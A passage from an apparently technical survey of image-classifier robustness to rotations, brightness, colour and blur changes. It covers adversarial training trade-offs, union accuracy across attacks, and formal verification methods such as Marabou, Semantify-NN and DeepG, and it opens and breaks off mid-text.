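| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 14% | 11% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 27% | 14% |
| InternVL | 21% | 14% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | 15% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16% | 17% |

These percentages count all changed answers, including those that change from wrong to right. Rotating a picture may also change the right answer to some questions, such as whether a squirrel is climbing up. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) raises the same worry about questions of spatial layout, but reports that photometric changes, which cannot alter the layout, flip answers about as often. A changed right answer is therefore unlikely to explain most of the flips. However, the rotation figures could easily miss changes at angles between the two tested.

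The picture's familiarity also seems to matter. Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, asked vision-language models whether two images showed the same object, one of them possibly rotated or rescaled. The models were almost always right about photographs and art, but much worse on symbolic sketches, particularly under rotation. Azulay and Weiss described a similar partial invariance in much smaller networks, where a prediction stays the same after a transformation only if the pattern is close to something in the training data.

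## Does robustness to one kind of change carry over to another?

In most experiments, robustness to one kind of change carries over to others partially at best, and training against one kind can weaken a network against another. Training on rotated and shifted images may therefore not protect a network against the changes in light and colour it will also encounter in use, or against an attacker who alters each pixel slightly.

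### Training against changes of brightness and colour

Worst-case training works as it does for rotations, with photometric parameters in place of angles and shifts. In *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022) used changes in brightness, contrast, hue and saturation. Changing the hue turns every colour by the same angle around a colour wheel, and changing the saturation scales the colourfulness of every pixel.

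Each change has a single parameter $\delta$ with an allowed range $[a,b]$. A gradient search for a harmful value repeats the step

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[a,b]}\Big(\delta + s\cdot\mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \delta}\Big)\Big)$$

where $s$ is a fixed step size and $\ell$ is the loss. The sign gives only a direction, up or down. Hsiung and colleagues allowed brightness offsets from −0.2 to 0.2 and took seven steps of about 0.07 in training, enough to cross the whole range.

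Gradients are more useful here than for rotations, because each pixel depends on the parameter in a simpler way. For a brightness offset $\beta$ and a contrast factor $c$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \beta}=\sum_i \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x'_i},\qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}=\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x'_i}$$

with both sums running over the pixels that are not clipped. There is no interpolation, so there are none of the kinks that appear when a rotated pixel's source position crosses a grid line. The loss can still have several peaks, particularly for hue, where the allowed range was the whole colour wheel, so the search needs several starting points.

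Gradient search also scales better than grid search to many parameters. Hsiung and colleagues compared the two on all four photometric changes and rotations of up to 10°. A grid with ten values for each of the five parameters would have 100,000 combinations, while five starts of ten gradient steps for each parameter take 250 steps. The gradient search found more failures with less computation.

### What training against small pixel changes does

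The most common defence against deliberate attacks is $\ell_\infty$ training. It uses gradients to search for the most harmful change of at most $\varepsilon$ per pixel to each training image, then trains the network on the changed images. Engstrom and colleagues had already found that networks trained this way are not robust to rotations and shifts.

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) found little transfer in either direction between robustness to pixel changes and robustness to rotations and shifts on CIFAR10. After $\ell_\infty$ training with $\varepsilon = 4/255$, accuracy was 71.0% under pixel changes but only about 9% under the worst rotation and shift, where a standard network scored 5.9%. Training on rotations and shifts gave about 83% accuracy under the worst of those and 0.0% under pixel changes.

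$\ell_\infty$ training can reduce accuracy under colour changes. On ImageNet, Hsiung and colleagues found that accuracy under the worst hue change was 50.9% for a standard network and 38.1% for an $\ell_\infty$-trained one. Most of this difference reflects the $\ell_\infty$-trained network's lower clean accuracy (62.4%, compared with 76.1%). But when they combined hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation, the standard network kept 28% of its clean accuracy and the $\ell_\infty$-trained network only 14%.

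Robustness can also fail to transfer between two changes that leave an image's content in place. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a vision transformer on blurred ImageNet images, which raised its accuracy on new blurred images from 64.9% to as much as 75.3%. Its accuracy on images with random pixel noise hardly changed, and fine-tuning on noise likewise made little difference to accuracy on blurred images. The study used blur and noise of fixed strengths and did not search for the worst case.

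### Average accuracy and union accuracy

A network that resists several attacks separately may still fail on most images, because different attacks can defeat it on different images. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, tested CIFAR10 networks against twelve attacks, including these four:

- $\ell_2$ changes the pixels by a total Euclidean distance of at most 0.5.
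- $\ell_\infty$ changes each pixel value by at most 8/255, or about 0.03.
- StAdv gives each pixel its own small displacement, so the picture warps locally instead of turning or shifting as a whole.
- ReColor applies one function to the colours of the whole image, so pixels of the same colour change in the same way.

The other eight attacks include simulated snow, pixelation, elastic warping and overlaid patterns. Average accuracy is the mean over all twelve attacks. Union accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly under all twelve.

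| Training | Clean | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_\infty$ | StAdv | ReColor | Average of 12 | Union of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ | 91.1 | 70.0 | 29.4 | 0.8 | 33.7 | 44.2 | 0.1 |
| $\ell_2$ + penalty | 89.6 | 70.3 | 34.2 | 17.4 | 51.0 | 48.9 | 5.9 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 85.5 | 59.4 | 51.0 | 6.3 | 56.3 | 48.7 | 1.3 |
| $\ell_\infty$ + penalty | 83.2 | 58.2 | 51.5 | 19.5 | 61.0 | 50.0 | 5.5 |

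The $\ell_2$-trained network has an average accuracy of 44.2%, yet almost every image fails under at least one attack. Both pixel-trained networks do much better against ReColor than against StAdv, probably because ReColor allows only small colour changes (up to 0.06). Its images therefore stay fairly close to the original pixel by pixel, while a slight warp can completely change the pixels along an edge. Hsiung and colleagues' hue changes, which cover the whole colour wheel, are also far outside the $\ell_\infty$ ball.

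The penalty discourages the network's scores from moving under the attack used in training:

$$R(f)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\;\max_{x'\in C(x_i)}\big\|f(x')-f(x_i)\big\|_2$$

Here $C(x_i)$ is the set of images that the attack can produce from $x_i$. It resembles the disagreement penalty that Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml used for rotations. Dai and colleagues justify it with a bound on the gap between a network's losses $L_1$ and $L_2$ under two attacks. If $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the average largest distances that the scores move under each attack, then with high probability

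$$L_1-L_2\le M\,(d_1+d_2)+D$$

where $M$ limits how fast the loss changes with the scores and $D$ allows for the limited number of samples. The penalty reduces only the distance for the known attack, so the bound does not guarantee any robustness to an unseen one. The improvement on StAdv and ReColor is an experimental finding, and it rests on gradient searches of 20 steps, which may have missed some failures.

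Training on a new attack can also reduce robustness to an earlier one. When Dai and colleagues trained an $\ell_2$-robust network further on StAdv alone, its StAdv accuracy rose from 2.1% to 54.5%, but its $\ell_2$ accuracy fell from 69.7% to 45.5%. When they applied the penalty in both stages of training, $\ell_2$ accuracy fell only to 62.2%.

Another option is to train on all the attacks from the start. Tramèr and Boneh proposed two versions, which train either on every attack's result for each image or only on the most harmful one. Dai and colleagues tried the second version with $\ell_2$, $\ell_\infty$, StAdv and ReColor, and it reached a union accuracy of 37.4% in 61 hours. Introducing the attacks one at a time, with the penalty, gave 34.9% in 27 hours and a higher average accuracy (58.9%, compared with 54.2%). On two other datasets, training on all the attacks from the start did better.

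### Is a trade-off unavoidable?

Tramèr and Boneh prove that pixel robustness and spatial robustness conflict in an invented classification task. The class $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One pixel, $x_0$, indicates the class strongly, and $d$ others each carry a very weak hint:

$$x_0\sim\mathcal N\big(y,\,1/\alpha^2\big),\qquad x_1,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal N(y\eta,\,1),\qquad \eta=\alpha/\sqrt d$$

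$\mathcal N(\mu,\sigma^2)$ is the bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. With $d=784$ and $\alpha=2$, $\eta$ is about 0.07. One weak pixel is almost useless for predicting the class, but the sign of the weak pixels' sum gives the right class 97.7% of the time, as does the sign of $x_0$.

An $\ell_\infty$ attack with $\varepsilon=2\eta$, or about 0.14, reverses every weak pixel's correlation with the label. The accuracy of the sum falls to 2.3%, while that of $x_0$ falls only to 95.7%, so a pixel-robust classifier must rely on $x_0$. But a small rotation or shift can move $x_0$ to any of $N$ positions among the weak pixels, where it is hard to distinguish from noise. For shifts of up to 3 pixels each way, $N$ is 49. A spatially robust classifier must therefore ignore $x_0$ and use the weak pixels. Tramèr and Boneh prove that the error rate, averaged over the two attacks, is at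 least $1/2-O(1/\sqrt N)$ for any classifier. For large $N$, then, no classifier does much better than always giving the same answer, which has an error rate of 1/2.

The proof relies on a single decisive pixel surrounded by interchangeable ones, whereas in photographs the evidence for a class is spread over shapes that remain recognisable after a rotation. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that the distributions used in the proof are much simpler than real data, but suspect that networks learn superficial statistics with similar properties.

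The conflict was much smaller on real images. A CIFAR10 network trained on the more harmful of the two attacks for each image classified 65.7% of images correctly under both attacks. Without any conflict, it could have reached 71.0%, the accuracy of the $\ell_\infty$-trained network under its own attack. The corresponding figures on MNIST were 83.8% and 91.4%.

Part of this gap may also come from a failure of training. Rotated and shifted CIFAR10 images have black edges, so a simple rule could send images with black edges to a rotation-trained network and all others to an $\ell_\infty$-trained one. Tramèr and Boneh point out that this rule would achieve the best possible average accuracy over the two attacks, yet training did not produce an equivalent model.

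In *Can we have it all?*, Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021) extended the argument to random rotations. In their task, the strong pixel stays at the centre and matches the class with probability $p$, while rotations rearrange the weak pixels. They prove that if accuracy under pixel attack is at least $1-\eta$, where $\eta$ is an error rate, then accuracy under random rotation is at most $\eta p/(1-p)$. The supplement states that the proof assumes many pixels and a change of at most $4/\sqrt d$ in each.

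The theorem is a weaker limit than it first appears, because it only prevents the accuracies under the two attacks from both exceeding $p$. A classifier that uses only the central pixel reaches this bound, since it is right with probability $p$ under either attack. If $p$ is 0.95, both accuracies can be 95%.

The experiments used rotations of up to 180° and pixel changes of up to 8/255. The table gives the percent accuracy of one type of network on CIFAR10.

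| Training | Clean | Random rotation | $\ell_\infty$ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.9 | 34.0 | 0.1 |
| Rotations | 85.0 | 83.8 | 0.0 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 80.1 | 33.1 | 44.9 |
| $\ell_\infty$, then rotations | 85.5 | 84.0 | 0.0 |
| Both together | 54.6 | 53.7 | 32.8 |
| Both together, gradually harder | 65.0 | 61.4 | 36.0 |

In this table, $\ell_\infty$ training barely changed accuracy under rotation, but combining the two kinds of training lowered accuracy. The network in the last row was trained with a curriculum that widens the range of angles and raises the pixel limit in three stages. The curriculum improved all three accuracies over ordinary joint training, so the training procedure caused part of the apparent trade-off. But the network was still 22 points behind the rotation-trained network on rotations and 9 points behind the $\ell_\infty$-trained one on pixel attacks.

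Equivariant architectures do not remove the conflict between robustness to rotation and robustness to pixel changes. Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo found in *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) that rotation-equivariant networks resist geometric attacks better than ordinary ones. But when Kamath and colleagues trained such networks on wider ranges of rotation, they too became less robust to pixel changes.

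### Training on combinations

Union accuracy is measured with one attack at a time, but a photograph can be tilted, dark and noisy at once. Tramèr and Boneh tested a mixed attack that splits a budget between changes, for example using half the maximum rotation and shift with half the maximum pixel change. It reduced the accuracy of their jointly trained CIFAR10 network from 65.7% to 56.0%, and of their MNIST network from 83.8% to 62.6%. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) argues that splitting the budget limits the attacker unreasonably, and instead combines the two changes with the full budget for each.

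Hsiung and colleagues applied up to six changes in sequence, each over its full range: the four photometric changes, a rotation and an $\ell_\infty$ change. The result depends on the order. For example, with a brightness offset of 0.2 and a contrast factor of 0.7, brightening a pixel of 0.9 first gives 1.1, which is clipped to 1 and then scaled to 0.7. Reducing the contrast first gives 0.63, and brightening then gives 0.83.

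Six changes have 720 possible orders, too many to try for every image. Hsiung and colleagues therefore search with a table of weights $Z$, in which $z_{ij}$ is the weight of change $j$ at position $i$ in the sequence. They build a blended image step by step,

$$x^{(i)}=\sum_j z_{ij}\,A_j\big(x^{(i-1)}\big)$$

where $A_j$ applies change $j$. The loss on the final blend has a gradient with respect to $Z$, so the search can raise the weights that increase the loss. It then rescales the rows and columns until each adds up to 1, and a standard assignment algorithm turns the weights into a single order. For an $\ell_\infty$-trained CIFAR10 network, accuracy under all six changes was 10.8% in random orders and 3.7% in orders chosen this way.

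Their training method, generalized adversarial training, starts from an $\ell_\infty$-trained network and trains it further on these combinations. Training from scratch was unstable. For ImageNet, they used random orders to save time, with these results:

| Changes combined in the test | Standard | $\ell_\infty$-trained | Trained on combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | 62.4 | 60.0 |
| Hue | 50.9 | 38.1 | 51.0 |
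| Hue, saturation | 45.8 | 33.9 | 48.2 |
| Hue, saturation, rotation, brightness | 25.8 | 14.4 | 42.2 |
| The same with contrast | 21.1 | 9.0 | 38.9 |
| The same with contrast and $\ell_\infty$ | 0.0 | 2.8 | 11.8 |

The new network was no more accurate than the standard one when only hue changed, but it gained an advantage as more changes were added. Its clean accuracy was 16 points lower than the standard network's, and most of that loss came from the $\ell_\infty$ training it started with. Training took about three days on 64 processors.

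On CIFAR10, choosing the order of the changes during training raised accuracy under all six from 18.8% to 21.8%, but lengthened training from 16 hours to 28. Searching for harmful parameter values mattered more. In a larger CIFAR10 network, training on the values found by searching gave 67.8% accuracy under the five changes other than $\ell_\infty$, compared with 47.5% for $\ell_\infty$ training on images transformed with random values. Those random images were generated only once, which probably put that method at a disadvantage. These accuracies were all measured with attacks, which can miss failures, whereas *TSS* proves robustness to certain combinations.

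### Changes with no formula

Some changes, such as a street going from day to night, have no short formula but can be learned from examples. *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020) proposes a model of natural variation $G(x,\delta)$, which turns an image $x$ and a parameter $\delta$ into a changed image. The model may be known in advance or learned from data. Training searches for values of $\delta$ that are hard for the classifier, and several such models can be chained to cover simultaneous changes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) contrasts this approach, which changes only the training procedure, with equivariant networks, which need a new architecture for each family of transformations. The approach depends on an accurate model of how the images vary.

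*Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) makes the allowed set explicit, so that a proof can refer to it. It uses a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that learns from pairs of original and changed images to describe each change by a short list of numbers $z$. Its decoder $g$ rebuilds the changed image from the original and $z$. The learned set for an image $x$ is then

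$$S(x)=\{\,g(x,z):\|z\|_2\le\varepsilon\,\}$$

This has the same form as the attack space of a rotation, with $g$ in place of $T$. The work uses such sets to train and certify classifiers against lighting changes and common image corruptions.

A certificate for $S(x)$ covers every image that the decoder can produce within the limit on $z$. Whether it covers every real change of lighting depends on how well the set matches reality. The paper measures this partly by the distance from each recorded changed image to the nearest image in the set. If that distance is small but not zero, the certificate does not cover the recorded image unless the proof also allows for an extra pixel change of that size. Images taken under lighting conditions missing from the training pairs may lie much further from the set. The set may also contain images that no real lighting could produce, and a classifier that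 fails only on those would not be certified, even though it handles real lighting correctly. The formula and the interpolation rule define the attack space for a rotation exactly, but further examples can only support, not prove, the claim that a learned set matches real changes.

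## How are brightness, contrast and blur verified?

Brightness, contrast and blur have exact formulas that are simple enough to write as extra layers at the front of the network. The extended network takes the transformation parameters as its input, so a verifier designed for small pixel changes can check a whole range of brightness offsets or blur strengths.

### One extra input for brightness

Without clipping, a brightness change adds the same offset $b$ to every pixel. Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, encode this with a new first layer that has one input for each pixel and one more for $b$. It computes

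$$x_i = x_i' + b,\qquad -\beta\le b\le\beta$$

The verifier fixes each $x_i'$ at its value in the photograph and lets only $b$ vary. If it also lets each $x_i'$ vary a little, the same layer represents both brightness changes and pixel noise.

A brightness change adds the same amount to both pixels, so it cancels in a score such as $x_1 - x_2$, as in the earlier toy network. But in an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $\beta$, the first pixel can fall by $\beta$ while the second rises by $\beta$, which lowers the score by $2\beta$. A proof over the whole ball therefore fails for a score of 0.2 at $\beta = 0.1$, because the score can reach zero.

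More generally, the value of a first-layer neuron with weights $w_i$ changes by at most $\beta\,|\sum_i w_i|$ under a brightness change, but by up to $\beta\sum_i|w_i|$ in the ball. The difference is large for neurons that detect edges, because their positive and negative weights nearly cancel. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) also uses the sum of the weights, whose sign determines whether a neuron's value rises or falls as the image brightens. The verifier adds the direction of this change as a constraint.

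The extra layer helps only if the verifier keeps track of $b$ from layer to layer, which interval bound propagation does not.

### What clipping changes

With clipping, the offset no longer always cancels. If $x_1 = 0.95$ and $x_2 = 0.3$, an offset of 0.1 gives 1 and 0.4, so the score $x_1 - x_2$ falls from 0.65 to 0.6.

Two ReLUs reproduce the clipping exactly:

$$\mathrm{clip}(t)=\mathrm{ReLU}(t)-\mathrm{ReLU}(t-1)$$

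Verifiers already handle ReLUs, but each ReLU that can switch on or off within the allowed range adds a kink that the verifier must relax or split. Pixels between $\beta$ and $1-\beta$ never clip, so they add no kinks. On MNIST, almost every pixel adds one because most pixels are completely black.

*Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) checks brightness and contrast by repeatedly halving the range for all pixels at once. This takes little computation because the pixels change together, so each halving only doubles the number of cases. Halving the ranges of $n$ independent pixels would leave $2^n$ cases.

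### Contrast and the product of two unknowns

Elboher and colleagues define a contrast change as stretching or shrinking each pixel's distance from a fixed grey level $\mu$:

$$x_i=\mu+c\,(x_i'-\mu),\qquad 1-\gamma\le c\le 1+\gamma$$

For a given photograph, $x_i'$ and $\mu$ are known numbers, so the formula is linear in $c$. If noise can also change the pixels, the formula multiplies two unknowns, $x_i'$ and $c$. Verification algorithms typically support only linear operations and the network's own activation functions, so one factor has to stay fixed. Elboher and colleagues fix the pixels and build a separate network for each photograph, with $c$ as its only input, so their encoding cannot combine contrast with noise.

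Fixing $c$ instead would allow noise but prove robustness at only one contrast level. A compromise is to split the range of $c$ into narrow pieces and enclose the product between linear bounds on each. The gap between the bounds is proportional to the width of each factor's range, so using ten pieces makes the gap ten times smaller but requires ten proofs.

### Hue, saturation and lightness

*Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) extended the added-layer approach to colour. Its tool, Semantify-NN, puts a layer in front of the classifier that computes the transformed image from the transformation parameters. For brightness and contrast together, this layer is the clipping formula above with $t=(1+\epsilon_c)\,x+\epsilon_b$.

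They number the colour wheel from 0 to 6, so one unit of hue is 60°. For a pixel with saturation $s$ and lightness $l$, the red value at hue $h$ is

$$R=d\,\varphi_R(h)+m,\qquad d=(1-|2l-1|)\,s,\qquad m=l-\tfrac d2$$

Changing the hue leaves $d$ and $m$ alone. The function $\varphi_R$ is 1 up to $h=1$, falls to 0 at $h=2$, stays there until $h=4$ and is back at 1 from $h=5$. It is piecewise linear, so four ReLUs express it exactly:

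$$\varphi_R(h)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(h-1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(h-2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(h-4)-\mathrm{ReLU}(h-5)$$

Green and blue use similar functions with the corners in other places. A red pixel with $h=0$, $s=0.8$ and $l=0.5$ has $d=0.8$ and $m=0.1$, so its red, green and blue values are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. Rotating the hue by 1.5 units, or 90°, changes these values to 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1, a yellowish green.

A saturation change of $\epsilon_s$ rescales each colour's distance from the lightness:

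$$R'=l+\frac{R-l}{s}\,\mathrm{clip}(s+\epsilon_s)$$

Lightness has a similar formula, again made of ReLUs.

Mohapatra and colleagues compared this with two ways of converting a colour change into pixel ranges. The naive conversion gives all pixels the same range, while the weighted one gives each pixel its own. They measured the largest change that each method could certify, averaged over 200 test images. For each image, the method had to rule out one randomly chosen wrong class. The last column gives the average smallest change at which a grid search found a failure, so no correct method can certify a larger average change. GTSRB is a collection of German traffic signs.

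| Network and change | Naive | Weighted | Added layer | Added layer + splitting | Failure found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, hue | 0.4° | 2.8° | 23.7° | 107.6° | 117.8° |
| CIFAR10, saturation | 0.003 | 0.019 | 0.169 | 0.389 | 0.404 |
| CIFAR10, lightness | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.080 | 0.273 | 0.303 |
| GTSRB, hue | 0.9° | 5.5° | 46.3° | 138.6° | 143.3° |
| GTSRB, saturation | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.380 | 0.435 | 0.444 |
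| GTSRB, lightness | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.134 | 0.332 | 0.365 |

With splitting, the certificates come within about 10% of the true limit, so a better verifier could gain little on these networks. However, the networks were small, and the CIFAR10 networks had a clean accuracy of only 60–70%.

Mohapatra and colleagues also prove a theorem that helps explain why splitting matters so much for hue. If a single pass of a linear-relaxation verifier certifies a set of images, it also certifies every weighted average of them. Averaging the red pixel above with its opposite on the colour wheel gives plain grey, so a single pass over half the wheel would have to certify a greyed-out image that no hue change produces. Unclipped brightness changes don't have this problem, because the average of two brightened copies is another brightened copy.

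### A classifier for taxiing aircraft

Elboher and colleagues tested their encodings on a prototype classifier from Airbus, intended to help pilots notice objects while taxiing. It takes 32 × 32 greyscale images, cut from video of real flights, and labels each one as an aircraft, a vehicle, a person or none of these. The network has about 8,000 ReLUs and classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images (85.3%) correctly.

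The verifier Marabou checked the 1,145 images and either returned a proof or a counterexample or gave no answer within the time limit. The brightness and noise rows leave out 48 images whose analysis took too long.

| Allowed change | Proved robust | Counterexample | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, up to 0.1 | 1,073 (97.8%) | 24 | 0 |
| Brightness, up to 0.5 | 958 (87.3%) | 139 | 0 |
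| Contrast factor, 0.9 to 1.1 | 1,103 (96.3%) | 42 | 0 |
| Contrast factor, 0.5 to 1.5 | 839 (73.3%) | 306 | 0 |
| Contrast factor, 0.1 to 1.9 | 241 (21.0%) | 901 | 3 |
| Pixel noise, up to 0.05 | 235 (21.4%) | 325 | 537 |
| Pixel noise, up to 0.1 | 14 (1.3%) | 829 | 254 |

Across all nine contrast ranges, 65% of the queries ended in a proof and 35% in a counterexample. Certified accuracy is lower than the table's percentages because it also counts as failures the images that the network got wrong before any transformation. Certified accuracy is 80% for brightness changes of up to 0.1.

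Elboher and colleagues conclude that the classifier is much more sensitive to noise than to brightness or contrast. The low share of proofs under noise is weak evidence for this, since Marabou left about half of the queries at 0.05 unresolved. The counterexamples are better evidence, because noise of 0.05 can fool the network on at least 30% of the images, compared with 13% for brightness changes ten times as large. Noise was also much slower to verify. Proofs took 70 to 84 seconds on average for brightness alone and 1,887 seconds for noise of 0.1.

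The definitions of brightness and contrast in this study don't clip pixel values, so a pixel of 0.8 brightened by 0.5 becomes 1.3, where a camera would record 1. The proofs for large offsets therefore don't cover the overexposed images a real camera would produce, and some counterexamples may be images no camera could record.

To save time, Elboher and colleagues relied on two facts: a proof for one range also covers every range within it, and a counterexample in one range also lies in every range containing it. For brightness and noise together, they arranged the limits in a grid and started from the smallest brightness limit and the largest noise limit. After a counterexample they lowered the noise limit, and after a proof they raised the brightness limit. This search follows the boundary between proofs and counterexamples without visiting every cell, and it settled 59% of the queries without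 running Marabou.

Work on object detection has used much smaller ranges. *VerifIoU* (2024) applied the same additive definition of brightness to two small networks that predict an object's bounding box, with offsets of at most 0.002 for one and 0.02 for the other.

### Blur as a moving kernel

Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, using a small table of weights called a kernel. When the kernel's size is the only parameter, one can try every size, as *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) points out. But when the blur's strength varies continuously, one can't try every value, so verification requires a proof that covers the whole range.

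An earlier method by Mziou-Sallami and Adjed takes the lowest and highest values in each pixel's neighbourhood and lets the pixel vary between them. This covers every possible blur of that size, but near a sharp black-and-white edge it lets each pixel take any value from 0 to 1 independently of the others. Even with 3 × 3 kernels, the method certified at most 30% of images for small MNIST and CIFAR10 networks, and none for some networks.

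Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, instead verify one kind of blur at a time. They use a strength $z$ between 0 and 1 that takes the kernel from "no change" to the full blur. For a diagonal motion blur three pixels long, the kernel is

$$P(z)=z\begin{pmatrix}0&0&\tfrac13\\0&-\tfrac23&0\\\tfrac13&0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

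Call the two matrices $A$ and $B$. Applying a kernel to an image $I$, written $I * P$, is a linear operation, so

$$I*P(z)=z\,(I*A)+I*B$$

$I*A$ and $I*B$, computed once, become the weights and offsets of a new first layer whose only input is $z$. For example, a pixel of 0.9 whose two neighbours on the diagonal are 0.3 and 0.6 has the blurred value $0.9-0.3z$, which reaches the average of the three, 0.6, at full strength. The encoding is like that for brightness, except that each pixel changes at its own rate. It needs no clipping, because an average of values between 0 and 1 stays in that range. Sharpening, which Brückner and Lomuscio encode in the same way, can push values outside that range, and a linear layer alone does not clip them.

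When the bounds are too loose, the method splits the range of $z$. It certified most cases with small kernels and low strengths, and some with large kernels and high strengths. The neighbourhood method certified no cases on the same networks.

The blurs this encoding covers differ somewhat from those of a shaking camera. At $z=0.5$, the image is an equal mix of the sharp photograph and the fully blurred one, whereas a camera that moved half as far would leave a streak half as long. Duong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) similarly object in *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* that mixing in fixed kernels for motion at 0° and 45° never produces the kernel for 30° or an uneven kernel.

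VeriDou, the tool from *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations*, gives each entry of the blur kernel its own variable and adds independent noise to each pixel after the blur. This order keeps the layer linear, since noise added before the blur would be multiplied by the unknown kernel entries, the same difficulty as with contrast and noise. The experiments covered five networks with up to 3.8 million parameters and counted only counterexamples that a standard measure of visual similarity rated as close to the original image. Noise alone gave counterexamples in 0–20% of cases, mixtures of fixed kernels in up to 53%, and free kernels combined with noise in 65–99%. For motion blur at various angles, the paper's supplement reports that 156 to 185 cases were proved safe with fixed kernels, and 53 to 126 with free kernels and noise.

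A larger set of images can't contain fewer failures, so it matters whether the added images are realistic. VeriDou's definition doesn't require the kernel entries to sum to 1. In the paper's example for motion between 0° and 45°, eleven entries can each reach 1/5, so the total can exceed 2 and more than double the image's brightness. Some of the counterexamples may therefore reflect changes in brightness rather than blur. The similarity limit removes the most extreme of these, but it doesn't guarantee that a moving camera could take the remaining images.

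A camera manufacturer's own model of blur may contain operations that verifiers don't support. *veriFIRE* (2026), a study of an industrial wildfire detector, therefore trains a second neural network to imitate the manufacturer's model. This second network takes four blur parameters, and a fixed layer inserts its output into a background image before the detector runs. The verifier can then check the whole chain as one network. The proof applies to the imitation, and *veriFIRE* argues that the imitation's error is negligible compared with the sensor's noise. A strict guarantee for the manufacturer's model would also need a proven limit on that error over the full range of the four parameters.

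## How can every rotated version of an image be enclosed in proven bounds?

An extra layer can represent brightness or blur exactly, because each pixel's value then changes along a straight line, apart from clipping. Under rotation, each pixel's value follows its own kinked curve, so a verifier needs proven bounds that enclose every curve. Tighter bounds include fewer images that no rotation can produce, so the proof is more likely to succeed.

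### The curve of a single pixel

Let $G(\kappa)$ be the value of one pixel in the transformed image, where $\kappa$ denotes the transformation parameters (here a single angle). As the angle grows, the pixel's source position moves along an arc around the image centre, and the graph of $G$ can have a kink wherever that position crosses a grid line.

Pixels far from the centre have the most irregular curves. Over a 30° rotation, the source position of a pixel 12 steps from the centre travels 6.3 steps and crosses several grid lines. If a digit's strokes lie along that path, the pixel may go from black to white and back more than once. The source position of a pixel one step from the centre travels only half a step, so its curve is much simpler.

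### Intervals, lines and bent lines

The simplest enclosure is an interval, which gives each pixel a fixed minimum and maximum. A tighter one uses a straight line below the curve and another above it:

$$\underline w^{T}\kappa+\underline b\;\le\;G(\kappa)\;\le\;\overline w^{T}\kappa+\overline b$$

A third option, from Batten and colleagues, uses several lines on each side. The lower bound is the highest of the lower lines at each $\kappa$, and the upper bound is the lowest of the upper lines:

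$$\max_{j\le q}\{\underline w_j^{T}\kappa+\underline b_j\}\;\le\;G(\kappa)\;\le\;\min_{j\le q}\{\overline w_j^{T}\kappa+\overline b_j\}$$

For example, take a single white pixel on a black background and shift the image sideways by $\kappa$ pixels, with $\kappa$ between −1 and 1. At the white pixel's original position, interpolation gives

$$G(\kappa)=\max(0,\,1-|\kappa|)$$

This tent function rises from 0 at $\kappa=-1$ to 1 at $\kappa=0$ and falls back to 0 at $\kappa=1$. The area between the bounds measures how loose an enclosure is. The interval [0, 1] over a range of width 2 encloses an area of 2.

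Sloping lines do no better here. A straight line's average height over this range equals its height in the middle. The upper line must be at least 1 in the middle, so its average is at least 1. The lower line can't be above 0 at either end, so its average is at most 0. Any valid pair of lines therefore encloses an area of at least 2.

With two upper lines, the upper bound becomes $\min(1+\kappa,\,1-\kappa)$, which matches the tent exactly. Together with a lower bound of 0, it encloses an area of 1. More lines would not reduce this area, because a lower bound formed by taking the maximum of several straight lines is convex. If it is at most 0 at both ends, it is at most 0 everywhere in between.

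Parameter splitting gives even tighter bounds on this curve. If the range is cut at $\kappa=0$, the curve is straight on each half, so a single line fits each half exactly, but the verifier has to run twice. Much of the difference between the methods below is whether they use better bounds on a few wide pieces or simpler bounds on many narrow ones.

### Why not bound each operation in turn?

Computing a rotated pixel involves sines, cosines, subtractions, absolute values, products and a sum. Earlier verifiers enclosed the result of each operation in an interval and passed that interval to the next operation, but every step adds some slack, which accumulates.

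In *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019) instead treated the whole chain as one function of the parameters and fitted lines directly to its output. They called their system DeepG. To check that the improvement didn't come only from using lines instead of intervals, they also built a version that bounds each addition and multiplication with lines. The table gives the percentage of images certified.

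| Transformation | Intervals, step by step | Lines, step by step | DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, up to 0.25 pixels | 0 | 14 | 90 |
| Scaling, up to 4% | 0 | 23 | 75 |
| Shearing, up to 10% | 0 | 12 | 38 |

### How DeepG fits a line and proves it

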